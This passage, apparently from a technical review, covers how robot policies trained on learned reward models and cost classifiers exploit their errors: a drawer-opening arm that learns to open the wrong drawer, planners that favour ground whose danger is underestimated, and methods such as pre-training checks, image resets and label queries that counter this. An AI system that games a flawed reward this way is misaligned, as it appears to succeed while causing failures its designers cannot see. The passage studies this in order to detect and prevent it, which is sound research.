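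Liang and colleagues also measured how many failures the models miss when no policy trains against them. Of 100 recorded runs of seven tasks, 70 had failed, half of them irreversibly, such as through drops and spills. Robometer missed 23 percent of failures on average across the tasks, and 46 percent in towel folding. The smaller RoboReward model missed 31 percent. Another model, VLAC, missed only 5 percent, but it also flagged most of the successful runs.

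The Robometer paper notes that the model cannot sense contact forces or the stability of a grip, so it may miss a failure until the failure is visible. A cost classifier that relied only on cameras would have the same weakness with a cup that is about to slip. Robometer is also not trained to predict the kind of safety-critical states that a constrained problem penalizes. The paper suggests adding a safety output, trained on safety labels, in future work.

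### Opening the wrong drawer

In their preprint of October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested Robometer, the reward model that did well on the bowl task, on a simulated arm told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. If it does not, and the arm has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the run is a wrong-object failure. The simulator's record of the drawer positions determines the outcome, so an error in the reward model cannot affect how a run is classified.

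The arm's controller was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Luo and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for 5,040 runs, using Robometer's success probability at the end of each run as the reward. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting policy in the same way and for as long, using the simulator's true measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They tested each trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

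| Reward during training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. After training on Robometer, the success rate rose to about 27 percent, but wrong-object failures also rose in all five training runs, by at least 9 percentage points each. A designer who checked only the success rate would have had no reason to look for these failures. When the policy was trained on the true signal, the change in wrong-object failures was small enough to be due to chance.

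The published recipe ends a run as soon as Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. Robometer had no false successes on the bowl task, but in a related set of drawer experiments, this test counted 89 percent of wrong-object failures as successes, compared with 73 percent of real successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. They built a full-scale drawer setup that matched the simulated one and gave each type of policy 120 trials.

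| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures nearly tripled with Robometer but barely changed with the true signal. The difference is 14.2 points (95 percent interval about 4 to 25), so its size is uncertain. But each of the three policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the true signal. The real-robot evidence covers only the drawer task and policies trained in simulation, so it doesn't show how the failure would develop if the arm kept learning on the real cabinet.

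### How a good accuracy score hid the failure

Before training, Robometer looked accurate on the starting policy's runs. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850 (chance would give 0.5). When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Let w be the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Then

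AUROC(all failures) = w × AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − w) × AUROC(other failures)

The starting policy produced 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures, so w was 0.17. Robometer separated the other failures, in most of which the arm made little progress, from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, it would still have been 0.76. Similarly, a cost classifier can have high overall recall while always missing one hazard, if that hazard makes up a small part of the test set.

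The wrong-object failures became more common because they scored far above most other runs, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all runs. Under the reweighting formula for a policy penalized for departing from its starting point, weak optimization makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it can replace. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both replaced low-scoring failures. In a second set of experiments with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared runs from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five training runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

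The formula uses the scores of the starting policy's runs and the amount by which training raised the average score. It predicts that success will rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the growth in wrong-object failures.

Strong optimization can produce a more visible failure. In other experiments by Luo and colleagues, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns, so training could concentrate on whichever pattern scored best. In one, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 runs and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Monitoring the success rate would have exposed this failure, but not the milder one in the main experiment.

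To test what Robometer had learned, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded runs with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", runs in which the arm had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than runs originally counted as failures because it had opened the top one. The scores evidently depended on the action but not on which drawer the instruction named. Robometer's training did include videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Liang and colleagues drew these pairs from different tasks across the whole dataset, so many of them probably differed in much more than the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene, which is a narrower version of the demand for failure examples that cover the state space.

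### Predicting which failures will spread

The condition for wrong-object failures to grow depends only on the starting policy's runs, so designers can check it before training. They run the starting policy, sort its runs into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score them with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with, the check predicts that they will become more common. The check takes 120 to 512 runs, about a tenth or less of the number used in training the policy once. On a real robot, a person can sort the runs by watching the videos.

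The stacking experiments show why the choice of competing runs matters. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a stack with the decoy usually replaced a stack with the target. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. The check therefore predicted trouble when the decoy was in that position.

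| Target's position | Decoy colour | Prediction for wrong-cube stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the last arrangement, the policy trained with both decoys and chose one position for both. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the red one well enough that the target's position was the better choice overall. Task success rose to 88 and 84 percent in the two arrangements, and wrong-cube stacks did not increase. In the flagged arrangement, training on true success eliminated wrong-cube stacks. Robometer's bias toward the second position was the same throughout, and whether it did harm depended on the target's position.

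The check was correct in all nine studies. It predicted an increase in five and no increase in four, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The nine studies are not independent, because they cover two tasks and eight use Robometer in some form. Across the drawer experiments with the 24 noise patterns, the gap between a failure's average score and the overall average correlated at 0.80 with how much the failure grew, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10. These correlations qualify the claim in *RoboReward* that benchmark accuracy is a meaningful proxy, since two reward models with the same accuracy can favour different failures.

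For a learned cost, designers could compare r − λĉ in place of the reward alone. Suppose the classifier misses a hazard completely, so that ĉ is zero in every run that contains it. If the hazard can replace any other run, the check would flag it when

average r over runs with the missed hazard > average r over all runs − λ × average ĉ over all runs

Raising λ lowers the right-hand side, so any hazard flagged without a penalty is still flagged when one is added. A hazard that isn't flagged at a low λ may be flagged later in training, when λ has risen. Luo and colleagues tested only rewards, so the version with a penalty remains untried.

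The check also works only for failures that someone has thought to label separately. Wrong-object failures were an obvious category in a scene with three drawers. If designers put all missed hazards into one group, low-reward hazards could lower the group's average reward and hide a high-reward one. The starting policy must also produce the failure often enough to measure.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

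Once the check flags a reward, training more gently only slows the failure, because wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score Robometer gives when the instruction names the wrong drawer. The resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer does not distinguish the drawers.

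Another simple rule cancelled the reward whenever the arm moved any object more than 1 millimetre, unless the instruction named that object. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful runs had nudged another drawer, so the rule cancelled the reward for almost every success. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in 25 of 512 runs, down from 88. A learned cost classifier could cause the same problem if it raised so many false alarms that the agent gave up the task.

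The repair that worked changes the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated run, the program resets every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. If the arm pulls out an upper drawer that the instruction didn't name, the drawer appears untouched in the new images, so opening it earns no credit.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing runs | Change in wrong-object failures after training |
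|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original images | 0.61 | 0.32 | +10.9 points |
| Drawer, reset images | 0.19 | 0.27 | +1.9 points |
| Stacking, original images | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, reset images | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% to 0% |

With the reset images, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the true signal, and success on the stacking task rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the Franka arm, policies trained on the reset images opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for those trained on the original images. As a control, Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without resetting anything. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the improvement came from the reset.

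The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It would be a poor fit for many learned costs. If the danger is damage to other objects, returning them to their places removes the evidence a cost classifier needs.

A repair that uses labels may transfer better. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled runs, of which 288 came from earlier collections that included policies optimized against learned rewards. The classifier scored wrong-object failures at 0.05, below the 0.12 it gave the average run. In six training runs on its output alone, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Some of the labels covered behaviour that optimization had produced, as did the questions that Singh and colleagues put to users. The classifier worked for one drawer task,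 and the simulator supplied its labels automatically, whereas people would have to label the runs of a real robot.

Even a correct task reward can leave a harmful side effect unpenalised. Luo and colleagues separately counted every run in which the arm pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres, including runs that also opened the middle drawer as instructed. The share of such runs rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the true task signal. The true signal measures only the middle drawer, so it doesn't discourage the arm from opening both. If the upper drawer held something fragile, the designers would need a separate cost for opening it, and a classifier for that cost would have to tell the two drawers apart.

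## Do navigating robots and vehicles exploit learned estimates of danger?

Robots that drive, walk or fly through unfamiliar places often depend on a learned estimate of danger. The estimate can be wrong on ground unlike its training data, and a robot that happens to cross such ground can get into trouble. The planner exploits the error only if it sends the robot there more often because the estimate is too low. Field trials have documented robots getting into trouble on unfamiliar ground, but they rarely document exploitation, because demonstrating it requires knowing the true danger of routes the robot did not take.

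### Labels from driving

A terrain costmap divides the ground into small cells and assigns each one a driving cost. A planner searches the map for the route with the lowest total cost, which usually includes a term for time or distance. The cost often combines danger, discomfort and delay in one number, so there is no separate cost limit or penalty multiplier, and the planner cannot distinguish a dangerous cell with a low estimate from good ground. A collision predictor works on a smaller scale, using a camera or depth image to estimate the probability that a movement will end in a collision.

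The labels often come from the vehicle's own sensors. *How Does It Feel?* (Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues, 2022) used about five hours of driving in an all-terrain vehicle and labelled each two-metre patch by how strongly the vehicle shook vertically over one second. Three people rated 220 short drives for difficulty, and the researchers chose the range of vibration frequencies that best matched these ratings (correlation 0.66). *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) used traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed its controller commands, where 1 means no slip and 0 means the robot is stuck.

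People can also supply labels by marking terrain types in camera images and giving each type a cost, but a single cost for "bush" does not distinguish a bush the vehicle can push through from one it cannot. A safety driver who takes over the controls also produces a label, though often a late one, as with the robot that drifted towards a tree before its supervisor stepped in. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,130 kilometres of GPS traces that drivers uploaded to a public map. It treats ground along a trace as passable and all other ground as unlabelled.

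Sensor labels and GPS traces cover only ground that a vehicle has crossed, so they leave out hazards that drivers avoid, such as cliffs. Each kind of label also captures only some harms. A map based on bumps would rate smooth ice as excellent ground, while traction labels would reveal the danger. Guaman Castro and colleagues note that their model cannot learn what cost to assign to obstacles the vehicle cannot cross. They therefore added a rule that blocks anything above a set height, and gave every unknown cell a fixed cost of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because of this fixed cost, the planner prefers an unknown cell to a known rough one with a cost of 0.6.

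Viswanath and colleagues found that their model learned little from passable examples alone. They trained one version only on driven routes and mapped roads. On 73 pairs of routes, each pair sharing the same endpoints, it scored heavily used routes just 0.035 higher than rarely used ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap widened to 0.200 when they added training targets, computed from aerial laser scans, that lower the scores of steep slopes, sudden drops and surfaces that reflect little light, such as water.

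### Why a planner favours underestimated ground

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a park (the numbers are invented). A paved path has a true cost of 10, which the map estimates correctly. There are also shortcuts over grass, each with a true cost of 12. The map's estimate for each shortcut is either 8 or 16, with equal probability and independently of the others. These estimates are unbiased because they average 12. A planner with the true costs would always take the path.

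| Shortcuts on the map | Robot takes a shortcut | Average predicted cost | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 97% | 8.1 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 8.0 | 12.0 |

The robot leaves the path whenever at least one shortcut has an estimated cost of 8. With five shortcuts, the probability of this is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 percent. Adding shortcuts lowers the average predicted cost of the robot's route and raises its average true cost.

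The general argument takes one line. Let route i have a true cost cᵢ and an estimate ĉᵢ = cᵢ + εᵢ, where each error εᵢ averages zero, and let k be the route with the lowest estimate. Then

E[ĉₖ] = E[ minᵢ ĉᵢ ] ≤ minᵢ cᵢ ≤ E[cₖ]

so the average error on the chosen route, E[ĉₖ − cₖ], is zero or negative. The first inequality is the one that makes cost critics err on the low side. The second holds because no choice of route can cost less than the best one. Choosing the cheapest of n routes is also a form of best-of-n sampling, the method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to overoptimize learned rewards.

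Estimation errors cancel along a long route fixed in advance, but a planner can pick underestimated cells at every step. Suppose a robot crosses 20 rows of cells, each with a true cost of 1 and an estimate of either 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely and independent of the other cells. If the robot can step to any of three cells in the next row, at least one of them has the low estimate seven times out of eight. A planner that always steps to the cell with the lowest estimate gets an average predicted total of 12.5 for a route whose true cost is 20. A planner that searches the whole map finds a route with a predicted total at least as low.

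On real maps the errors are rarely independent, because a model that misjudges one patch of tall grass will probably misjudge the next. A shared error leaves the planner fewer chance underestimates to pick from, but it affects every route through tall grass, which makes it a blind spot. Errors also change the planner's choice only if they are large enough to change the ranking of routes. If each shortcut's estimate were off by only 1, it would be 11 or 13, and the robot would never leave the path.

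A penalty on unfamiliar ground counteracts the effect. If the planner adds 4 to the estimate for every shortcut, the estimates become 12 or 20 and the robot stays on the path. But the robot also misses some good routes. Without the penalty, a shortcut with a true cost of 5 would have an estimate of 1 or 9, and the robot would always take it. With the penalty, the estimate is 5 or 13, and the robot takes the shortcut only half the time.

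Researchers could also test for exploitation by comparing the model's average error (predicted minus true cost) on the routes the planner chose with that on the routes it rejected between the same points. If the average is lower on the chosen routes, the planner is selecting underestimates. In the field, researchers would also have to drive the rejected routes. In a driving simulator, such as those in which Chirra and colleagues trained policies on learned costs, the true cost of any route is available.

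The closest thing to this test is an offline benchmark by Viswanath and colleagues. They took 356 human-driven trajectories, averaging 412 metres, and had a planner find paths between the same endpoints on five costmaps. For each map, they divided the average cost per cell along the planned path by the average along the human's path. The ratio was 0.93 on their own map and 0.23 on the map from OVerSeeC, a rival system that uses a vision-language model to classify regions of satellite images. The planned path on the OVerSeeC map was also 8 percent shorter than the human's, and they describe it as "a shortcut through terrain the human avoided".

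A planner that selects cells whose cost is underestimated would produce this pattern, but the ratio alone doesn't show that this happened. A planner minimizes the map's cost and a human driver does not, so the ratio would usually fall below 1 even on a perfect map. OVerSeeC may also have overestimated the cost of the human's route. Drivers follow habit as well as terrain, as the paper notes, and nobody drove the shortcut to check whether it was passable.

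### Terrain costmaps in the field

Learned costmaps have reduced the number of times people must step in. Guaman Castro and colleagues drove three off-road courses with their learned costs and again with only the height rule.

| Course length | Interventions, height rule only | Interventions, learned costs added |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 7 | 3 |
| 3,150 m | 9 | 6 |
| 950 m | 11 | 7 |

The safety driver intervened only if the vehicle missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres or was about to hit something. These counts do not show whether the 16 remaining interventions happened on ground that the map rated as safer than it was.

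A separate test exposed an error that an optimizer could exploit. The researchers drove the vehicle at different speeds along a 200-metre trail with similar ground throughout, and compared the predicted cost with the cost measured from the vehicle's shaking.

| Speed | Predicted cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.093 | 0.038 |
| 5 m/s | 0.163 | 0.055 |
| 7 m/s | 0.201 | 0.084 |
| 10 m/s | 0.195 | 0.106 |

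The predictions are too high at every speed, but above 7 metres per second they level off while the measured cost rises another 26 percent. Guaman Castro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data at high speeds. A planner free to choose its speed would incur no extra penalty for accelerating from 7 to 10 metres per second. In their navigation trials the vehicle drove at about 3 to 3.5 metres per second, so the planner could not exploit the error.

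The *EVORA* experiments tested what happens when a planner avoids unfamiliar ground. Cai and colleagues' traction model also estimates how common a patch's features were in the training data:

confidence = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Here p is the estimated density of the patch's internal features, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities found in training. The planner penalizes any patch whose confidence is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0, it penalizes only patches more unusual than any in the training data.

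The first tests of avoiding unfamiliar terrain were in simulation, using data from two real forests, one for training and one for testing. Two pairs of start and goal points were chosen to highlight the danger of unreliable predictions, and each was run ten times at every threshold for what counted as unfamiliar. Avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the success rate by up to 30 percent. At a threshold of 0.75 nearly every run succeeded, but the journeys took longer.

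Cai and colleagues ran the field test on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They trained the traction model on five minutes of walking and then sent the robot through vegetation much taller than any in the training data. They compared planning with and without the penalty over three round trips, or six one-way trials. Without the penalty, the robot got stuck, and people had to steer it back to ground from which the planner could find a route. With the penalty, it reached its goals sooner and needed no help.

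Six trials on a course chosen to contain unfamiliar vegetation are modest evidence that avoiding it helps, but they don't show that the planner exploits its learned estimates. Cai and colleagues attribute the trouble to dead ends in the planner's search, caused by an imperfect map and noisy traction. The confidence score flags unreliable predictions, whether or not they are too optimistic, and the test did not compare predicted with actual traction in the tall vegetation.

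An indoor race in the same study comes closer to showing a wrong estimate affecting the choice of route. A small car could take a short path through artificial bushes or a longer detour. One planner assumed that the wheels never slip and added a penalty for vegetation. With a small penalty, the car took the short path, where traction differed greatly from the planner's assumption, and collided more often. With a larger penalty, it took the detour.

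*EVORA*'s own planner also took the short path, but it simulated each route with the average of the worst traction outcomes instead of assuming full grip. At its best setting, which averaged the worst 80 percent of outcomes, it completed all five races and had the best time. The short path was therefore worth taking, and the other planner collided because it misjudged how the car would move there. That planner's no-slip assumption was a fixed rule, so the race is only an analogy for errors in a learned estimate.

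### Old maps and new obstacles

A map made from satellite images and aerial scans can be out of date by the time a robot uses it. Viswanath and colleagues tested their long-range map on a Warthog, a large wheeled robot, at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. The long-range planner supplied waypoints, and a short-range planner steered around obstacles using the robot's own sensors. On one route, the robot met a heap of sand missing from the map. The short-range planner stopped the robot, the system added a high-cost region where the heap was, and the long-range planner found a way around.

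The long-range map showed clear ground where the sand heap was, so the planner sent the robot towards it. This single case doesn't show that the planner tends to choose places where the map is out of date, but the selection argument gives a reason to expect that in some settings. If landslides or floods have blocked several routes since the survey, a planner that relies on the old map will keep choosing whichever route used to be best, even if it is now blocked. The map in these trials was static, and the paper lists short-lived obstacles and seasonal change among the things it cannot account for.

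The trials also measured how much the map helped when it was right. On the four routes where the researchers tested the robot both with and without the long-range planner, operators had to intervene twice with it and 14 times without it. On one of these routes, the robot without the long-range map could not see the flat ground behind an embankment, so it climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to a lake. On three longer routes, the team did not test the short-range planner alone because of hazards such as quarry edges. This was sensible, but it means that nobody measured how the short-range planner's estimates would have failed on the routes where failure would have been most dangerous.

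The map's known errors on these routes were mostly false alarms. The planner sometimes went around lightly wooded ground that a human would have driven through, and its paths on the four routes averaged 5.5 percent longer than a human driver's. Comparing the planner's path with a human's can reveal such errors, but there is no human path to compare with if the map underestimates the danger of a patch on a route no human has driven.

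### Collision predictors

Much of the research on robots that steer by camera aims to recognize when the collision predictor is unreliable. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. A poor reconstruction indicates an image unlike those in training, and the robot then switches from its learned predictions to a cautious fixed behaviour. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50 percent faster than a baseline that was always cautious. The study did not test whether a planner without this fallback would exploit the predictor's mistakes.

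Richter and Roy doubt that the popular ways of measuring a network's uncertainty work on inputs very different from the training data. Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues use one of these, Monte Carlo dropout, in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (2022). The method repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and treats the spread of the answers as uncertainty. Their small flying robot scores every action sequence in a fixed library by its predicted collision cost, adjusted for uncertainty, and combines this with the direction to the goal. The selection argument applies here, since a larger library gives the robot more opportunities to choose a sequence whose collision cost was underestimated by chance. The uncertainty adjustment helps only if the spread is wide where the predictor is wrong, and in unfamiliar states a network can be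 wrong even when the spread is narrow.

Uncertainty can also control a robot's speed. If the predicted collision cost grows with both speed and uncertainty, the planner slows down where the model is uncertain. Collisions there do little damage because the robot is moving slowly, and they provide the training labels the model lacked. The robot can then drive faster as uncertainty falls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) applies a related idea to avoiding pedestrians. In simulation, its policy detects pedestrians who behave in unfamiliar ways and avoids them more cautiously than a policy that ignores uncertainty.

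Whether a policy can exploit a danger prediction also depends on how the system uses it. In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy receives the predicted probability of a collision as an input, alongside the camera image and the target object. If the reward for such a policy depends on actual collisions in a simulator, training encourages the policy to learn when the prediction is unreliable. If the reward depends on the prediction itself, the policy could learn to exploit its errors. *DevGRU* (2026) uses a classifier on depth images to trigger corrections to the robot's upcoming waypoints when the predicted collision probability is high enough. If the classifier misses a hazard, the waypoints stay unchanged and the robot may hit something, but the trigger does not steer the robot towards hazards that the classifier misses.

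*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) measured how well several signals predict collisions for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. It reports AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | AUROC for predicting collisions |
|---|---|
| The agents' own outputs, such as action scores | 0.301 to 0.673 |
| Distances from a depth sensor | 0.759 to 0.832 |
| Recent movement history | 0.862 to 0.981 |

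Values below 0.5 mean that, for some agents, the signal tended to rate safe decisions as more dangerous than risky ones. The movement history did best because an agent that has just hit a wall often hits it again, so the history is little help in predicting the first contact. Predicting that contact requires depth readings, though they miss some boundaries that have no visible surface. The benchmark did not train the agents to lower any of these signals, so the results are evidence of weak danger signals, not of exploitation. The results suggest that a designer who used an agent's own scores as a learned cost would start with a poor classifier. Choosing a slightly lower-scoring action would seldom help, since at most 4 percent of risky decisions had a safe alternative with nearly the same score.

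### Hazards that nobody labelled

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses a navigation task in which researchers can tell whether the model was wrong about a place because it had no labels there. Most navigation studies don't allow this. An agent moves around a square that contains a goal region and a trap. A program standing in for a human user labels each position as good, unsafe or neutral, and four neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent then plans its route with a reward of 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The model is a learned reward, but its "unsafe" class serves as a learned cost classifier.

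During training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to go around the trap to reach the goal. Reddy and colleagues first collected labels in the usual way, from paths the agent took during training. Some paths were random and others came from a policy that optimized the current reward model. With either kind, the reward model recognized none of the unsafe states, and the agents failed 75 percent of the time in the test.

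These failures came from missing labels. The trap lay between the agent and its goal, so an agent with no information about the trap would tend to run into it whether or not the model's errors made it attractive.

Their alternative method asks the user about hypothetical behaviour. The program synthesizes positions that the agent has never visited and requests labels for them. It searches for four kinds of position:

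- those on which the four networks disagree most
- those with the highest predicted reward
- those with the lowest predicted reward
- those least like the positions already labelled

With these questions, the model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap during the test. Collecting the labels did not require sending the agent into the trap.

The search for high predicted reward also found an error that would have attracted an agent. The first labelled examples were demonstrations that crossed neutral ground to reach the goal, further up and to the right. The model extrapolated this trend and predicted high reward beyond the goal, so the search produced positions in the upper right corner of the square. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the model before any agent acted on the error. The optimizer found a flaw in a reward learned for navigation,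 as exploitation requires, but it searched imagined positions instead of moving a robot.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the design of the task. Reddy and colleagues deliberately used different starting points for training and testing, and they let the program jump from the starting point to any position on the map. When they tested the agents from the training start, those trained on the usual labels did as well or better. A simpler program that requested labels for random positions also learned, but more slowly. In this task, leaving out the questions on which the networks disagreed hurt performance, but leaving out only the high-reward questions did not.

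In a second task, a top-down car-racing video game, questions about situations with low predicted reward mattered most. Unsafe states were rare in ordinary driving, and these questions added examples of the car leaving the road. The program used a model of the game, trained on random driving, to keep its imagined drives realistic, because people cannot easily label a blurred or impossible scene. A delivery robot would need a similar model of streets. If that model were trained only on recordings of dry streets, it would be unlikely to generate black ice for anyone to label.

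## How far do learned costs fall short of true costs in simulated benchmarks?

In a simulator, researchers can train a policy on a learned cost and then score it with the true one, which off-road studies can rarely do. In most of these comparisons, policies trained on a learned cost were about as safe as policies trained on the true cost, and often safer, though they usually earned less reward. Exceptions include a simulated hopping robot that was trained on a simple learned cost and ended up at more than ten times its cost limit. The papers on the three methods below all report the true cost of the finished policy, but not how often the learned cost missed hazards in the states that this policy visits.

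### How one label covers a whole run

Chirra and colleagues call their method RLSF, short for reinforcement learning from safety feedback. Each of its labels covers a whole segment of a run, so a network has to work out which steps of an unsafe segment were to blame. Let p(s, a) be the network's estimate that a state and action are safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its estimated probability of a safe label is the product of p over the steps. With y = 1 for a safe label and 0 for an unsafe one, the natural loss for one segment is

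loss = − y log(Π p) − (1 − y) log(1 − Π p)

The product makes this loss hard to use. If an untrained network outputs about 0.5 for every step, the product over a 500-step run is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. In a test, the gradients of this loss quickly vanished or exploded.

RLSF therefore replaces 1 − Π p with Π (1 − p). The loss then splits into one term per step, so training becomes ordinary classification in which every step carries its segment's label. Chirra and colleagues prove that the new loss is never smaller than the original. But the substitution changes an unsafe label from evidence that at least one step was unsafe to evidence that every step was.

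The best possible estimate under the new loss is

p(s, a) = d_g(s, a) / (d_g(s, a) + d_b(s, a))

where d_g is how often the state and action occur in segments labelled safe, and d_b how often they occur in segments labelled unsafe. The learned cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half, which makes it a majority vote. For the delivery robot, with one label per run and invented counts, the vote could go as follows.

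| What the robot does | Times in safe runs | Times in unsafe runs | Estimate | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on open pavement | 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives beside the tram tracks | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Drives on the tram tracks | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hits a low chain that no labelled run contains | 0 | 0 | undefined | whatever the network outputs | 1 |

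### A guarantee that needs labels everywhere

The first three rows contain a false alarm but no missed hazard, and Chirra and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An unsafe state never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so d_g is zero there and the learned cost is 1. The only possible errors are safe states that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For any policy π,

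Ĉ(π) − C(π) = expected discounted number of steps in safe states where d_b > d_g

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so a policy that meets the cost limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost.

The proof assumes that the feedback is "sufficient", meaning that every state has some chance of appearing in the labelled data. For a state with no such chance, the estimate is zero divided by zero, as in the last row of the table. A real network still outputs a number for the chain, and if that number is above one half, the robot has a blind spot that the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee therefore rules out missed hazards caused by spreading one label over many steps, but hazards that never appear in the labelled data can still be missed.

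The proof also treats each state separately, which a neural network doesn't do. Suppose 20 labelled frames show a chain, all from unsafe runs, but the network cannot distinguish them from 300 frames of open pavement from safe runs. It then pools the counts and its estimate is 300/320, or 0.94, so the chain counts as safe although people labelled it correctly.

RLSF is designed to keep the assumption roughly true by collecting labels as the policy reaches new states. It converts each state s into a short binary code, sgn(As), where A is a fixed random matrix and sgn keeps only the signs. A state is novel if no labelled state has the same code, and the evaluator labels every new run that contains enough novel states. As the policy stabilizes, novel states become rarer and fewer runs are sent for labelling.

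The codes compare states by angle, so doubling every number in a state leaves the code unchanged. A robot's state rarely changes this way, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed that ReLU networks become unjustifiably confident when their inputs are scaled up like this. The code also ignores the action, so a new and dangerous action in a familiar state does not trigger a question. Chirra and colleagues tried including actions, but performance got worse.

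Novelty sampling still did better than the usual alternatives. In one comparison it generated about 1,950 queries on average, and the other methods had a budget of 2,000. Picking the runs the classifier was least certain about beat picking runs at random but did worse than picking novel ones. That shortfall fits the problem of blind spots, where a classifier can be confident and wrong. Chirra and colleagues also confirmed that the network's predictions were less accurate on novel runs than on familiar ones. Each sampling result averages only three training runs.

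### Results with known and learned costs

The first six tasks in the table below allow no unsafe steps, and for these it gives the percentage of steps that were unsafe. The last four allow the robot a limited total cost per episode. The known-cost columns come from PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a penalty multiplier, and RLSF uses the same algorithm with its learned cost.

| Task | One label per | Reward, known cost | Reward, learned cost | True violations or cost, known cost | True violations or cost, learned cost |
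|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | run | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | run | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Blocked Swimmer | run | 22.6 | 16.1 | 3.91% | 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | run | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Hopper | run | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Walker2d | run | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | step | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | step | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
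| Point Push (limit 35) | step | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |
| Car Push (limit 35) | step | 3.1 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

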